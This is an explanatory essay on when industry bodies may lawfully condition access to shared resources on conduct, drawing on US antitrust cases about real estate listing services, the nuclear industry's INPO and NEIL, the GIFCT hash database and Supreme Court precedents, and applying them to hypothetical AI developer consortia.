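# When Industry Bodies May Condition Access to Shared Resources on Conduct: Antitrust Lessons from Real Estate Listing Services for AI Consortia

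## Listing services, competition law and the question

A multiple listing service (MLS) is a shared database in which competing real estate brokers pool the homes they have for sale. Most homes on sale in the United States appear in one, according to the law firm Skadden (2022). Regional associations of brokers own and operate these databases, and a broker who wants to use one must accept the association's rules. These rules are terms that competitors jointly impose on one another, which US competition law (antitrust law) treats with suspicion. Government agencies and private firms have been challenging them in court for more than forty years. Their cases form an unusually full record of when competitors may make access to a valuable shared resource depend on conduct. AI developers could face the same issue if they shared a model, a dataset or a set of tests and admitted only firms that followed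 safe practices.

### How a listing service works

In the late 1800s, brokers met at the offices of their local associations to swap information about properties they were trying to sell. *Multiple Listing Service (MLS)*, by the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the brokers' national trade body, describes the bargain as "Help me sell my inventory and I'll help you sell yours." NAR counts more than 500 MLSs today.

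A sale usually involves two brokers. The listing broker works for the seller, advises on the asking price, advertises the home and enters it in the MLS. The cooperating broker works for the buyer, searches the database for suitable homes, visits them with the buyer and helps close the purchase. *In the Matter of Realcomp II, Ltd*, Kovacic's 2009 opinion for a unanimous Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, describes this division of labour. At that time every listing carried an offer of payment to whichever broker brought the buyer, typically half of a six percent commission. Only members could use the MLS, but it sent less detailed listings to public websites.

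Realtors made the rules at Realcomp, the MLS in that case. It served four counties in southeastern Michigan and had about 14,000 members. Seven local boards and associations, each made up of competing realtors, owned it and chose its governors, who all had to be realtors. A member who broke its policy on website listings risked a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, a long suspension or expulsion.

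Pooling listings helps both sides of a sale. A seller who hires one broker reaches the buyers of every member, and a buyer can search one source instead of contacting many brokers. NAR (2026) made this case to the Justice Department in May 2026, when the department sought comments on new guidance for collaboration among competitors. NAR has an obvious interest in that guidance, but Kovacic, whose opinion went against the MLS in his case, agreed about the benefits. He found the MLS a better way to match buyers and sellers than newspaper advertisements, flyers or lawn signs. He also said it had network effects, meaning that its value to each user rises with the number of other users.

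Network effects make exclusion from a listing service harmful. Suppose ten brokers in an invented town, Alder, pool all 500 of their homes for sale. Nine charge a percentage of the price and do everything for the seller. The tenth, Dunn, has 20 of the listings, charges a flat $500 and leaves sellers to show their own homes. If the other nine expel Dunn, they can still search 480 homes, while Dunn can search only its own 20. Dunn could start a second database, but would have to persuade brokers to list homes in a system that no buyers use yet. Public websites would not help Dunn's sellers reach buyers if those sites take their listings from the MLS.

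### What the law asks of a joint rule

Antitrust law does not presume that cooperation between competitors is harmful. The FTC tells businesses in its guide to the subject that trade associations, joint ventures and standard-setting bodies often do competition no harm and frequently help it. Cooperation becomes a concern when competitors stop acting independently or gain market power by acting together.

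The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", but courts have long read it as covering only unreasonable restraints, since almost any contract restrains somebody. Section 2 outlaws monopolising a market, or attempting or conspiring to do so. The FTC lists fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual, though prosecutors usually keep criminal charges for plain cases such as price fixing. An association that adopts a doubtful access rule is at greater risk from civil suits, in which a firm that proves it suffered harm can recover three times its losses and obtain a court order against the practice.

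Section 1 applies only to agreements. An Alder broker who decides alone never to work with Dunn does not violate it, but nine brokers who decide this together may, especially if they hold market power. The FTC draws the same distinction. Only Section 2 applies to a firm acting alone, and it requires monopolisation or a real threat of it. The law treats the two cases differently because an agreement among competitors removes independent decision-makers from the market, which a single firm's decision does not do.

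The Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League et al* (2010) largely prevents the nine from escaping by incorporating the listing service and calling its rules the decisions of one company. The 32 teams of the National Football League had formed a joint company to license their logos. The company gave Reebok an exclusive ten-year licence for headwear and declined to renew the licence of American Needle, a rival hat maker, which sued. The teams argued that they were a single enterprise and so could not conspire with themselves. The justices unanimously disagreed, because each team was an independently owned business with its own interests, and the joint company was their instrument when it licensed what each owned separately. The deciding factors were who controlled the body and whether they would otherwise compete. By that reasoning, rules that ten rival brokers write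 through Alder MLS Inc. are agreements among the brokers. The Justice Department has argued similarly in a suit over a Massachusetts listing service, pointing out that associations of competing brokers have an economic incentive to restrain competition.

Finding an agreement settles only that Section 1 applies. Courts then choose between two ways of judging it.

The per se rule makes a small group of agreements illegal without inquiry into their effects. The Supreme Court's *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018) describes these as restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". The standard examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers and rigging bids. If all ten Alder brokers agreed to charge six percent, a court would not consider evidence that six percent was a fair price.

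Courts judge nearly all other restraints, including most rules of joint ventures, under the rule of reason, which weighs a restraint's harms to competition against its benefits case by case. The burden of proof shifts back and forth between plaintiff and defendant. Suppose the Alder service requires the listing broker to send an agent to every viewing. Dunn, who cannot do that for $500, sues.

1. **Harm.** Dunn must first prove that the rule substantially harms competition in the market, which is more than proving that it harms Dunn. Direct proof would be higher commissions, fewer sales or worse service since the rule came in. Indirect proof would be that the service has market power, together with some evidence that the rule damages competition. Market power is the ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing so much business that it does not pay.
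2. **Justification.** If Dunn succeeds, the service must show a benefit to competition. It might prove that thieves had been posing as buyers, that sellers had begun to keep their homes out of the database, and that accompanied viewings brought them back.
3. **Less restrictive alternative.** If the service succeeds, Dunn must show that it could reach the same end with less harm to competition, for example by requiring sellers to check and record each visitor's identity.

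The first step has been by far the hardest for plaintiffs, though the difficulty of each step depends on the evidence. A group of professors told the Supreme Court that since 1977 courts had disposed of 809 of 897 rule of reason cases because the plaintiff failed to show substantial harm. The Court cited the figure in *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston*, its 2021 decision on limits that the NCAA, the governing body of US college sport, had placed on what universities could give their athletes. The opinion also recalls a case about a joint venture of moving companies with about six percent of its market. That small share was enough to end the analysis, because customers could go elsewhere. Small consortia therefore have a good deal of freedom, but an MLS that lists almost every home in town cannot rely on the same argument.

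The third step is also less severe than its name suggests. In *Alston* the Supreme Court agreed with the NCAA that a business need not use the least restrictive means available, because a clever lawyer can always imagine a slightly less restrictive rule. The NCAA still lost, because the trial court had found its limits on education-related benefits "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary" to achieve the competitive benefits it had proved. In Alder, Dunn therefore needs an alternative that is substantially less restrictive and works about as well. Identity checks that stopped only half the thefts would probably not be enough. Some lower courts add a final weighing of harm against benefit for rules that survive all three steps. The Supreme Court's version does not include this weighing, and the Court warned in *Alston* against treating the steps as a rote checklist.

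Three more terms recur in disputes over access. A **group boycott** is an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with another firm, or to deal with it only on set terms. Expelling Dunn for charging too little would be a clear example, and the FTC considers boycotts of price cutters especially likely to cause concern. It once acted against a national toy retailer that had persuaded several manufacturers not to supply low-price warehouse clubs with a full range of toys. The term is broad enough to cover, in form, any access rule backed by expulsion, even a ban on entering false listings. Plaintiffs like to use the term because courts have condemned some boycotts per se, but whether a particular access rule is unlawful usually depends on the power of the group behind it and the reason for the rule.

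**Tying** means selling one product only to buyers who also take a second one. The Alder service would be tying if it admitted only brokers who bought its own insurance. One of the FTC's examples resembles a safety requirement. A drug maker sold its schizophrenia medicine only together with its own blood-monitoring service, although many other companies could have done the monitoring. According to the FTC, this raised the price of treatment and kept independent providers out, and the company settled by agreeing not to prevent others from offering the service. The objection was to the compulsory supplier, so nobody had to show that monitoring was unnecessary. A consortium that requires a safety test is likewise in a better position if members may use any competent tester. The Supreme Court has treated some ties as illegal per se, but lower courts have begun to prefer the rule of reason.

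An **ancillary restraint** is a restriction that is subordinate to a legitimate joint activity and reasonably necessary to it. Alder's brokers can require each other to enter accurate details and to remove homes once they sell, because a database full of errors would be of little use. A rule setting commissions is not ancillary, because the database works just as well without it. The Supreme Court used sport to make the same distinction. Teams must agree on how many players take the field or there is no game, but college football had functioned well without the limits that the trial court struck down. A venture also cannot save a restraint by relabelling it as a feature of the product.

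### The question for AI, and where the comparison may fail

The AI version of the problem concerns a consortium, a body through which competing firms run a shared resource and set its rules. Suppose several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, jointly control a model, a dataset or an evaluation (a test of what a model can or will do) that other developers would benefit from using. Could they make access conditional on safe conduct? They might require members to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, or to report serious incidents to the other members. A firm that did not comply would lose access, so the rule would have force without a regulator. The same arrangement would also let established companies shut out a cheaper rival and cite safety as the reason. Antitrust law has to distinguish these two uses, and the MLS cases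 are largely about how to do so.

The MLS cases are an imperfect guide, though, mainly because most MLS rules concern commerce: how brokers charge, what services they must provide, and where they advertise. Courts could ask whether such a rule helped or hurt the brokerage market, and both the harms and the benefits fell on people who buy and sell homes. A rule against releasing a dangerous AI model may chiefly protect people who are not customers of any AI developer. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court repeated that it will not excuse a restraint because it serves a social aim other than competition. One of its examples was a 1978 case in which an engineers' association lost after defending limits on price competition as a protection for public safety. The FTC, however, says that professional associations may adopt reasonable ethical codes designed to protect the public, and it expects most such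 codes to help competition or consumers. The MLS cases do not settle how far a safety rule can rely on the FTC's more generous view.

The shared resources may also differ. Brokers in a town like Alder can hardly work without the database, and every new listing makes it more useful to all of them. But a test suite may be about as useful to a developer whether three firms use it or thirty, and a capable developer might build its own. How closely the comparison fits therefore depends heavily on what AI consortia share today.

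### Three kinds of access rule

An access rule is any condition that a firm must meet to use a shared resource. Some access rules concern what a firm is or what it pays, while others, called conduct conditions, concern how it behaves. The disputes over multiple listing services (MLSs) can be grouped fairly well by whether the contested rule governs who may join, how members compete, or what members do outside the shared resource.

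According to the FTC, the early cases struck down realtor boards' membership rules that kept certain brokers out of the MLS altogether, at a time when access was considered key to selling homes. The leading test for such rules comes from a 1980 appeals court decision, *Realty Multi-List*. In Alder, such a rule might admit only brokers with an office in the town. An AI consortium might admit only companies above a certain size, or only those the existing members approve.

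Rules on how members compete let a broker in and then limit what the broker may offer. Alder's rule about viewings is one example. Another is a rule the Justice Department challenged in 2008, when it sued the MLS of Columbia, South Carolina. That rule made brokers negotiate the price and attend the closing even for customers who would rather have done some of the work themselves and paid less. The same suit challenged the MLS's power to exclude brokers from outside Columbia, which is a rule on who may join. One association can easily have both kinds of rule, and they can serve the same end. Alder's viewing rule is worded the same for all ten brokers, but nine already send an agent to every viewing, so it changes the business of only one. For AI, a duty to test models before release would be a rule on how members compete, since it affects the cost and timing of what they sell.

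Some rules govern what members do outside the shared resource. NAR's Clear Cooperation Policy is the best-known example. A broker who advertises a home to the public must also enter it in the MLS within a set time, which limits the broker's freedom to market it only through a private network. Skadden reported in 2022 that two private listing services had sued over the policy as a group boycott. NAR has since added a policy that gives sellers more choice in how to market a home, which NAR's *Hot Topics for Brokers* describes as working alongside Clear Cooperation. An AI consortium would have a similar rule if it required members who use its test suite to follow safety practices even for models they never run through the tests. Such a rule could be the most useful one for safety, because a model can be dangerous whether or not it goes through the tests. It is also the hardest to defend as an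 ancillary restraint, since the test suite would work equally well without it.

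## How control of a shared resource makes a conduct rule enforceable

A firm can drop a mere pledge as soon as keeping it becomes expensive. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives two examples of failed voluntary schemes. In one, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme begun in 2004. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. In the other, electric utilities that had opposed rules on toxic coal ash followed a voluntary plan instead, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

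The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement a regulator but cannot replace one. Control of a shared resource still gives an industry body some power of its own, because the body can cut off a firm's access without first going to a regulator or a court.

### When a firm complies

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how large the threat has to be. Let c be the cost to a firm of following a rule, and p the chance that the consortium detects a violation and withdraws access. V_in is what the firm earns with access, before it pays for compliance, and V_out is what it earns without access. A firm that follows the rule ends up with V_in − c. A firm that ignores the rule keeps V_in if nobody notices and drops to V_out if somebody does, so on average it ends up with V_in − p × (V_in − V_out). Following the rule is the better choice when

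c < p × (V_in − V_out)

The right-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, which is the value of access multiplied by the chance of losing it.

Suppose the listing service in Alder tells brokers to check the identity of everyone who views a home. The service catches half of the brokers who skip the checks and cuts off their access to its database. The checks cost one broker $2,000 a month. This broker earns $10,000 a month with the database and $2,000 without it, because few buyers would see its listings. The expected loss from skipping the checks is 0.5 × ($10,000 − $2,000) = $4,000 a month. That is more than the checks cost, so the broker does them.

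Now suppose a public website starts taking listings directly from brokers, so that the same broker could earn 8 outside the service. The expected loss from cheating falls to 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1, which is less than the 2 the broker saves by skipping the checks, so it skips them. Even if the service caught every violation, the broker's loss would only equal that saving, so better detection would not give it a financial reason to comply.

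Under a bare pledge, V_in and V_out are equal because a firm that breaks its word loses no access. The expected loss is therefore zero, and only firms that would have acted safely anyway keep the pledge. Real firms also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, and some managers care about safety for its own sake, so pledges work better in practice than in the model. Access rules may work less well than in the model, which assumes that members will exclude any firm they catch breaking the rule, because members may be reluctant to expel a large firm whose contributions they value.

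### Why an effective rule looks like market power

The identity checks can be enforced in Alder only while brokers outside the service do badly. A court is likely to treat that as a sign of market power, which can determine whether a suit has a chance of succeeding, as the moving-company case showed. If a consortium defends itself by arguing that firms do well without it, it also concedes that its safety rule has little force.

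A consortium can partly avoid this conflict. V_out measures harm to one firm, while antitrust law is concerned with harm to competition. A small AI developer might depend heavily on a shared test suite even though its customers had a dozen other suppliers. The consortium can also lower c, the cost of complying, and raise p, the detection rate. With a cost of 2 and a detection rate of one half, access must be worth more than 4 to make the rule enforceable. If audits raise the detection rate to 0.8, the threshold falls to 2.5, and if the consortium also halves the cost of complying, it falls to 1.25. A consortium that wants its safety rule to work without dominating a market should therefore first look for rules that cost little to follow and inspections that reliably detect violations. Members could instead make access worth more by agreeing not to do any business with outsiders, but that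 would come close to a plain boycott.

### Fines, audits and outside assessors

A consortium may prefer fining a member to expelling it, but it cannot collect a fine larger than the value of access to that member. If access is worth 2 to a broker and the listing service demands 3, the broker will resign and lose only 2. Realcomp backed its fines with the threat of suspension and expulsion. A deposit paid on joining would let a consortium collect more from a firm that leaves, although firms would weigh the risk of losing the deposit before joining.

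Graded penalties do not raise this ceiling, but they help because expulsion is often too drastic to be a credible threat. When members expel a broker, they lose access to that broker's listings, so they will hesitate to expel anyone for submitting a form late, and brokers who know this will submit forms late. Members lose much less from a warning or a short suspension, so they are more likely to impose one. Keeping expulsion in reserve also gives a member that has committed a minor breach a reason not to commit a serious one.

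Audits raise the detection rate, p, and their value depends on how much a firm has to lose. Suppose compliance costs 2. When access is worth 8, raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts the expected loss from cheating from 1.6 to 2.4, which is more than the cost of complying. When access is worth 2, the expected loss can't exceed the cost of complying even if detection is certain.

Outside assessors address a different weakness, which is that the members of a consortium are rivals. Each has a reason to find fault with its competitors and has secrets it does not want them to read. An assessor with no stake in the market can see those secrets more safely, and the accused firm and a court will find its verdict easier to trust. Suitable assessors can be scarce, though, because much of the expertise is within the industry. The US nuclear industry largely uses its own people as assessors.

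### Nuclear plants and their insurer

In 1979 a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania persuaded American nuclear utilities that one company's accident could ruin them all. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a speech in which the head of Detroit Edison told fellow executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect plants. After the accident the industry also gained Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders.

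The shared resource is NEIL's insurance, which covers plant damage, decontamination and interruptions to power output. NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). A utility that lost its policy would probably struggle to replace it, so V_out is low. An antitrust plaintiff's lawyer would cite the same market share as evidence of market power.

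Insurance alone had not led operators to police each other in this way. They already had liability cover from another insurer when the accident happened, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Since 1975, federal law had also required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it occurred. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, argues that a mutual insurer is better than an ordinary one at getting competitors to watch each other.

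Members of NEIL have reason to watch one another. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reports that NEIL can charge each member an extra premium of ten times the annual one after heavy losses, and that it requires a good credit rating or collateral to make sure members can pay. NEIL has never charged this extra premium.

Trout writes that a NEIL policy requires INPO membership. In the oil spill commission's more exact account, a plant's licence holder must either be an active member or promptly tell NEIL that it has left and show how it will obtain equivalent oversight. The alternative matters for antitrust as well as for safety, because it lets a firm meet the standard without belonging to the group. In practice, no licence holder had left by the time of the commission's report, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss ending the cover of any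 that did.

INPO puts a lot of effort into detection. At the time of the commission's report, it inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including preparation and review. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, which the utilities paid according to how many reactors each owned.

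The penalties escalate. INPO grades every plant from one to five, and its president reveals the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a private session each year. An executive whose plant receives a four must explain it there. NEIL's staff may read the grades at INPO's office, and NEIL charges lower premiums for plants with top grades. The ultimate penalty is loss of insurance. INPO has no legal power to shut a plant; only the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can do that.

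INPO prevailed in a dispute with Philadelphia Electric in the 1980s, but it took more than three years and needed a shutdown that only the regulator, the NRC, could order. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were asleep on the job. Further inspections, a stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive did not solve the problems. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO criticised the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and Taylor and Wolak report that safety and reliability improved. Neither Taylor and Wolak nor the commission mentions any threat to the company's insurance.

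The wider record is encouraging. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and that by 2010 the figure had been above 90 percent for three years. That figure mainly measures reliability, but other evidence bears more directly on safety. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after the accident, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. The country has not had another major nuclear accident.

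It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Taylor and Wolak consider it a major factor, but they list several others. The NRC changed its own oversight after the same accident. The number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25, which spread common procedures across more reactors. Some state regulators began to reward owners for keeping plants running, and new wholesale electricity markets did the same. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are also no non-members to compare them with.

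It is even harder to say how much the threat of losing insurance contributed. Claims Journal attributed INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and critical but private peer review, not to costly penalties. The oil spill commission found something similar in the chemical industry, where a trade association can expel firms that break its safety code, but later analysis gave more credit to executives who pressed their peers to comply. No utility has lost its NEIL cover for leaving INPO, but this does not show whether the threat mattered, since a fully effective threat would never have to be carried out.

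Privacy also affected the quality of the inspections. INPO at first circulated its reports throughout the industry to shame poor performers. The scholar Joseph Rees, whom Taylor and Wolak quote, read dozens of them and found that inspectors were softening their language because the reports made powerful chief executives nervous. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive later said discussions had become more candid. An AI consortium that published every finding about a member might likewise learn less.

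INPO has had more trouble recruiting newcomers. In April, Camacho reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit, partly because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Another possible reason, based on the model, is that a company with no reactor to insure has little to lose by staying outside. That may change as plants open, because insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whom to cover and at what price. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

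### A database of terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit body through which technology companies share information about terrorist material online. Its main shared resource is a database of hashes, which are strings of numbers that identify a file but cannot be used to recreate it. When one member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database so that other members can check their own sites for the same video. The database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

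A platform must meet six conditions to join. It must

- ban terrorist or violent extremist activity in a public policy,
- handle users' reports and appeals,
- show interest in technical tools against such content,
- publish regular figures on what it removes,
- commit itself publicly to the United Nations' human rights principles for business, and
- support civil society groups that challenge extremism.

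GIFCT's *Membership* page adds that members pay annual dues. They must also sign an information-sharing agreement before using the database. Most of the six conditions concern how a platform runs its whole business, not just how it uses the hashes.

The GIFCT (2022) code of conduct sets out an unusually clear scale of penalties for misusing its tools. A member may receive a private correction, a warning, a temporary ban, or a permanent ban that can include loss of membership. GIFCT may also take legal action over harmful breaches of its agreements. GIFCT's board hears about every correction, transparency reports describe warnings and temporary bans without naming the firm, and permanent bans become public. A member has ten business days to appeal. GIFCT relies on an advisory programme for its six membership conditions, and the programme's staff help applicants meet them and members keep meeting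 them.

Some companies did change what they do. GIFCT reports that in 2025, among platforms working with the programme, six made a public commitment to human rights and three produced a transparency report for the first time. Seven new members joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic. These self-reported figures count policies and reports, which take less work than finding and removing content. They do not show whether platforms now carry less terrorist material, or whether the companies would have taken the same steps anyway.

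GIFCT demands much less once a platform has joined. Each member decides how to use the database and need not remove content that matches an entry. By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on only about 2 percent of the hashes, so most entries had no recorded second opinion on whether they belonged there. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* criticises the lack of any enforcement mechanism and warns that companies can cite their membership as proof that they have met their responsibilities.

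The case of X, formerly Twitter, suggests that a large platform can leave without serious loss. BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*, which relays a report by The Sunday Times, says that while X belonged to GIFCT, other members thought its membership and board seat damaged the group's credibility because of Hamas content on the site. X, a founding member, left in 2025. GIFCT announced no penalty, said that X wanted to focus on its internal safety work, and thanked it for its contributions. X may have had other reasons to go, but its position resembles that of the Alder broker who could earn 8 outside the service. A company with its own moderation staff and software can probably do without the hashes more easily than a small platform can.

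A few large competitors also control the database. The board consists of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, plus up to two members that the others elect each year, according to GIFCT's *Governance* page. GIFCT's managers consult the board on penalties, and the same board makes the final decision on appeals. It also helps confirm new members, including TikTok, which competes with Meta and YouTube for viewers.

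## Joint control and market power

Meta, Microsoft and YouTube help decide whether their competitors may join GIFCT, but having that power does not by itself violate US antitrust law. Excluding a competitor becomes a serious legal risk when the firms doing it dominate a market or control something that rivals need and cannot reasonably replace. The Supreme Court developed that test in cases about railroad terminals, news reports and office supplies. A single company that keeps its own resource to itself faces much less legal risk. This difference worked against Compass, the largest US residential brokerage, when it sued Zillow, the largest online home-listing site.

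### Railroad terminals in St. Louis

The oldest of these disputes led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). Twenty-four railroads met at St. Louis and none passed through. About half ended on the Illinois bank of the Mississippi, so they had to cross the river and get past steep hills to reach the city's businesses. For a time they could choose among three independent systems: two toll bridges with their connecting tracks, and a ferry that carried railway cars. In 1889 the financier Jay Gould and several railroads agreed to form a company to buy terminals and run them as one system. It started with the first bridge and the main station, then took over the second bridge and finally the ferry.

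By the time the government sued, fourteen of the twenty-four railroads owned the whole system. Each appointed one director, and a new owner needed the directors' unanimous consent, so any owner could block a new one. Other railroads could apparently use the terminals at the same charges, but no contract gave them the right to. The owners had also promised to send all their cross-river traffic through the system, which left little business for anyone who might build a competing system.

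The Court held that this arrangement violated Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act, but its reasoning was narrow. It said that companies could ordinarily combine to own terminals for their exclusive use, because others could build their own. Others could not do so at St. Louis, where the owners' lawyers had admitted, in arguing for a single system, that the cost to any one company was "prohibitive". The Court accepted that a single system was useful, but held that a system everyone must use has to be "the impartial agent of all" who depend on it.

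The government asked the Court to break the company up. The Court kept that as a last resort and told the owners to submit a plan that would let any existing or future railroad become a joint owner on equal terms. A railroad that did not want to become an owner could use the terminals on nearly the same terms. The owners had to release each other from their promise to use no other terminals, and a trial court would settle disputes over admission.

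The Court required equal terms but still allowed any conditions that were "just and reasonable". A rule requiring trains to pass a brake inspection before crossing the bridge would probably have complied with the order, if it also applied to the owners' trains.

### The Associated Press

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the members of the Associated Press (AP), even though newspapers could survive without AP. AP was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that combined its own staff's reports with local news from its members, who could not supply that local news to anyone else. The papers bound by this rule made up about 65 percent of the country's English-language dailies and about 83 percent of their circulation.

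AP's board could admit a newspaper without charge if the paper competed with no existing member. If a competing member objected, the applicant had to win a majority vote of the members, give up any exclusive rights to other news services, and pay 10 percent of all regular dues AP had collected from members in the same local field since 1900. The payment came to $1.43 million for a new morning paper in New York. The trial court found that AP had designed the payments partly to compensate members for facing a stronger competitor.

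AP replied that other agencies also sold news, so its own reports were not indispensable. The Court refused to make indispensability the test. It quoted the trial court's observation that a monopolist can seldom shut its competitors out altogether, and that its monopoly "is measured by the handicap he can impose". The handicap here was large because papers with 96 percent of morning circulation took AP's service, and the trial court had found that no newspaper could afford to gather the world's news alone. The justices condemned the by-laws on their face, without requiring proof of actual damage.

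AP could still restrict admission after losing the case. The order only barred members in the applicant's own city and field from imposing or waiving conditions of admission, and required the by-laws to state that the effect of admitting the applicant on those members' business was irrelevant. AP's ban on supplying news to outsiders was not illegal on its own, and the order suspended it only until AP changed its admission rules. A consortium may therefore be able to reserve a database for members, as long as members cannot use admission to keep out their own competitors.

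AP could fine or suspend a member with no right of appeal, and the Court, borrowing from an earlier case, called the combination "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for commerce and punished violations. This is a concern for anyone planning to enforce safety through access, because an AI consortium with a safety rule would deliberately be doing much the same thing.

### A stationery cooperative

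Forty years later the U.S. Supreme Court was more tolerant of private discipline. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops in the Pacific Northwest. One member, Pacific, sold both wholesale and retail. The cooperative banned members from doing both in 1974 but exempted Pacific. In 1977 Pacific changed owners and did not report it, which apparently broke another rule. The members expelled Pacific in 1978 without notice, a hearing or an explanation.

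Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same price as members, but it lost the yearly rebate that members received from the profits. Pacific's last rebate was about $10,000, and its total sales that year were about $7.6 million.

An appeals court ruled the expulsion illegal per se because the cooperative had given Pacific no chance to defend itself. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It said that antitrust law does not require joint ventures to hold hearings, so the lack of one cannot turn a lawful expulsion into a per se violation. Nor does holding a hearing make an illegal boycott lawful. Fair procedure had mattered in a 1963 case against the New York Stock Exchange because the exchange needed a securities statute to shield it from antitrust liability, and the Court read that statute as protecting only self-regulation that was fundamentally fair. An AI consortium that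 relied on a statutory exemption might face the same condition.

The Court noted that the boycotts it had previously condemned per se had often cut a firm off from a supply, facility or market it needed to compete. The boycotting firms had frequently been dominant, and there was usually no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. A buying cooperative is different because it lets small shops get better prices and needs rules to function. Expelling a member therefore cannot be illegal per se unless the cooperative has "market power or exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". Pacific had shown neither. The Court sent the case back for review under the rule of reason, without declaring the expulsion lawful.

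*Northwest* is consistent with *Associated Press*, in which AP lost even though its news was not essential. Under *Northwest*, a plaintiff can show either market power or exclusive access to something essential, and AP's members plainly had market power.

Two footnotes in *Northwest* bear on the design of access rules. In one, the Court observed that dealing with a firm on worse terms might itself justify per se treatment if it put the firm at a severe disadvantage, so a consortium that gave outsiders a late or degraded version of a test suite would not necessarily be safe. In the other, the Court considered Pacific's claim that the members had known about the change of ownership all along and had really expelled Pacific for selling wholesale. Such a motive "might be more troubling", and a court could infer hostility to competition if the expulsion had little to do with the cooperative's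 legitimate purposes. A consortium that expels a low-priced rival over a late safety report will therefore want to show that it treats other late reports the same way.

### When a joint body counts as many firms

The terminal company, AP and the stationery cooperative were each legally a single organisation. In *American Needle*, the case about the football teams' logo company, the U.S. Supreme Court cited all three as examples of organisations whose decisions Section 1 covers. It also cited a group of mattress manufacturers that controlled Sealy, Inc., the owner of their shared trademark, and used the company to assign each manufacturer a territory. A focus on control can also help defendants, because legally separate companies under one controlling owner may count as a single actor.

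The teams argued that they had to cooperate to produce football. The Court replied that this need justified judging most of their joint decisions under the rule of reason but did not exempt them from Section 1.

The decision leaves some uncertainty about when a joint venture counts as one firm. The law firm Pillsbury read it as accepting that this sometimes happens, within unclear and possibly narrow limits. The federal government had proposed treating firms as one where they have "effectively merged" part of their operations and the restraint has no significant effect on competition outside that part. The Court found it unnecessary to adopt that test. AI developers that share a test suite but sell competing models would probably fail the government's test anyway if their access rule governed how members release those models.

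### When one firm refuses

Section 1 is stricter on groups partly for practical reasons. As the Court explained in *American Needle*, a judge can prohibit a particular agreement and leave most business conduct untouched. If plaintiffs could challenge any restraint of trade by a single firm, judges would have to review almost all internal business decisions, and firms might compete less hard for fear of being sued.

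Section 2 therefore rarely requires a company to help its rivals. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The defendant owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the joint ticket and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the ordinary retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it. Turning away willing buyers suggested that the company was giving up short-run profit to weaken a competitor.

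The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004) kept that exception narrow. Verizon ran the established local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 statute required it to share parts of the network with new competitors. A law firm claimed that Verizon had also violated the Sherman Act by serving those competitors badly. The Court rejected the claim, reasoning that even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with. It placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2 liability. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, so its conduct did not suggest that it was sacrificing profit, as the defendant's conduct had in *Aspen*.

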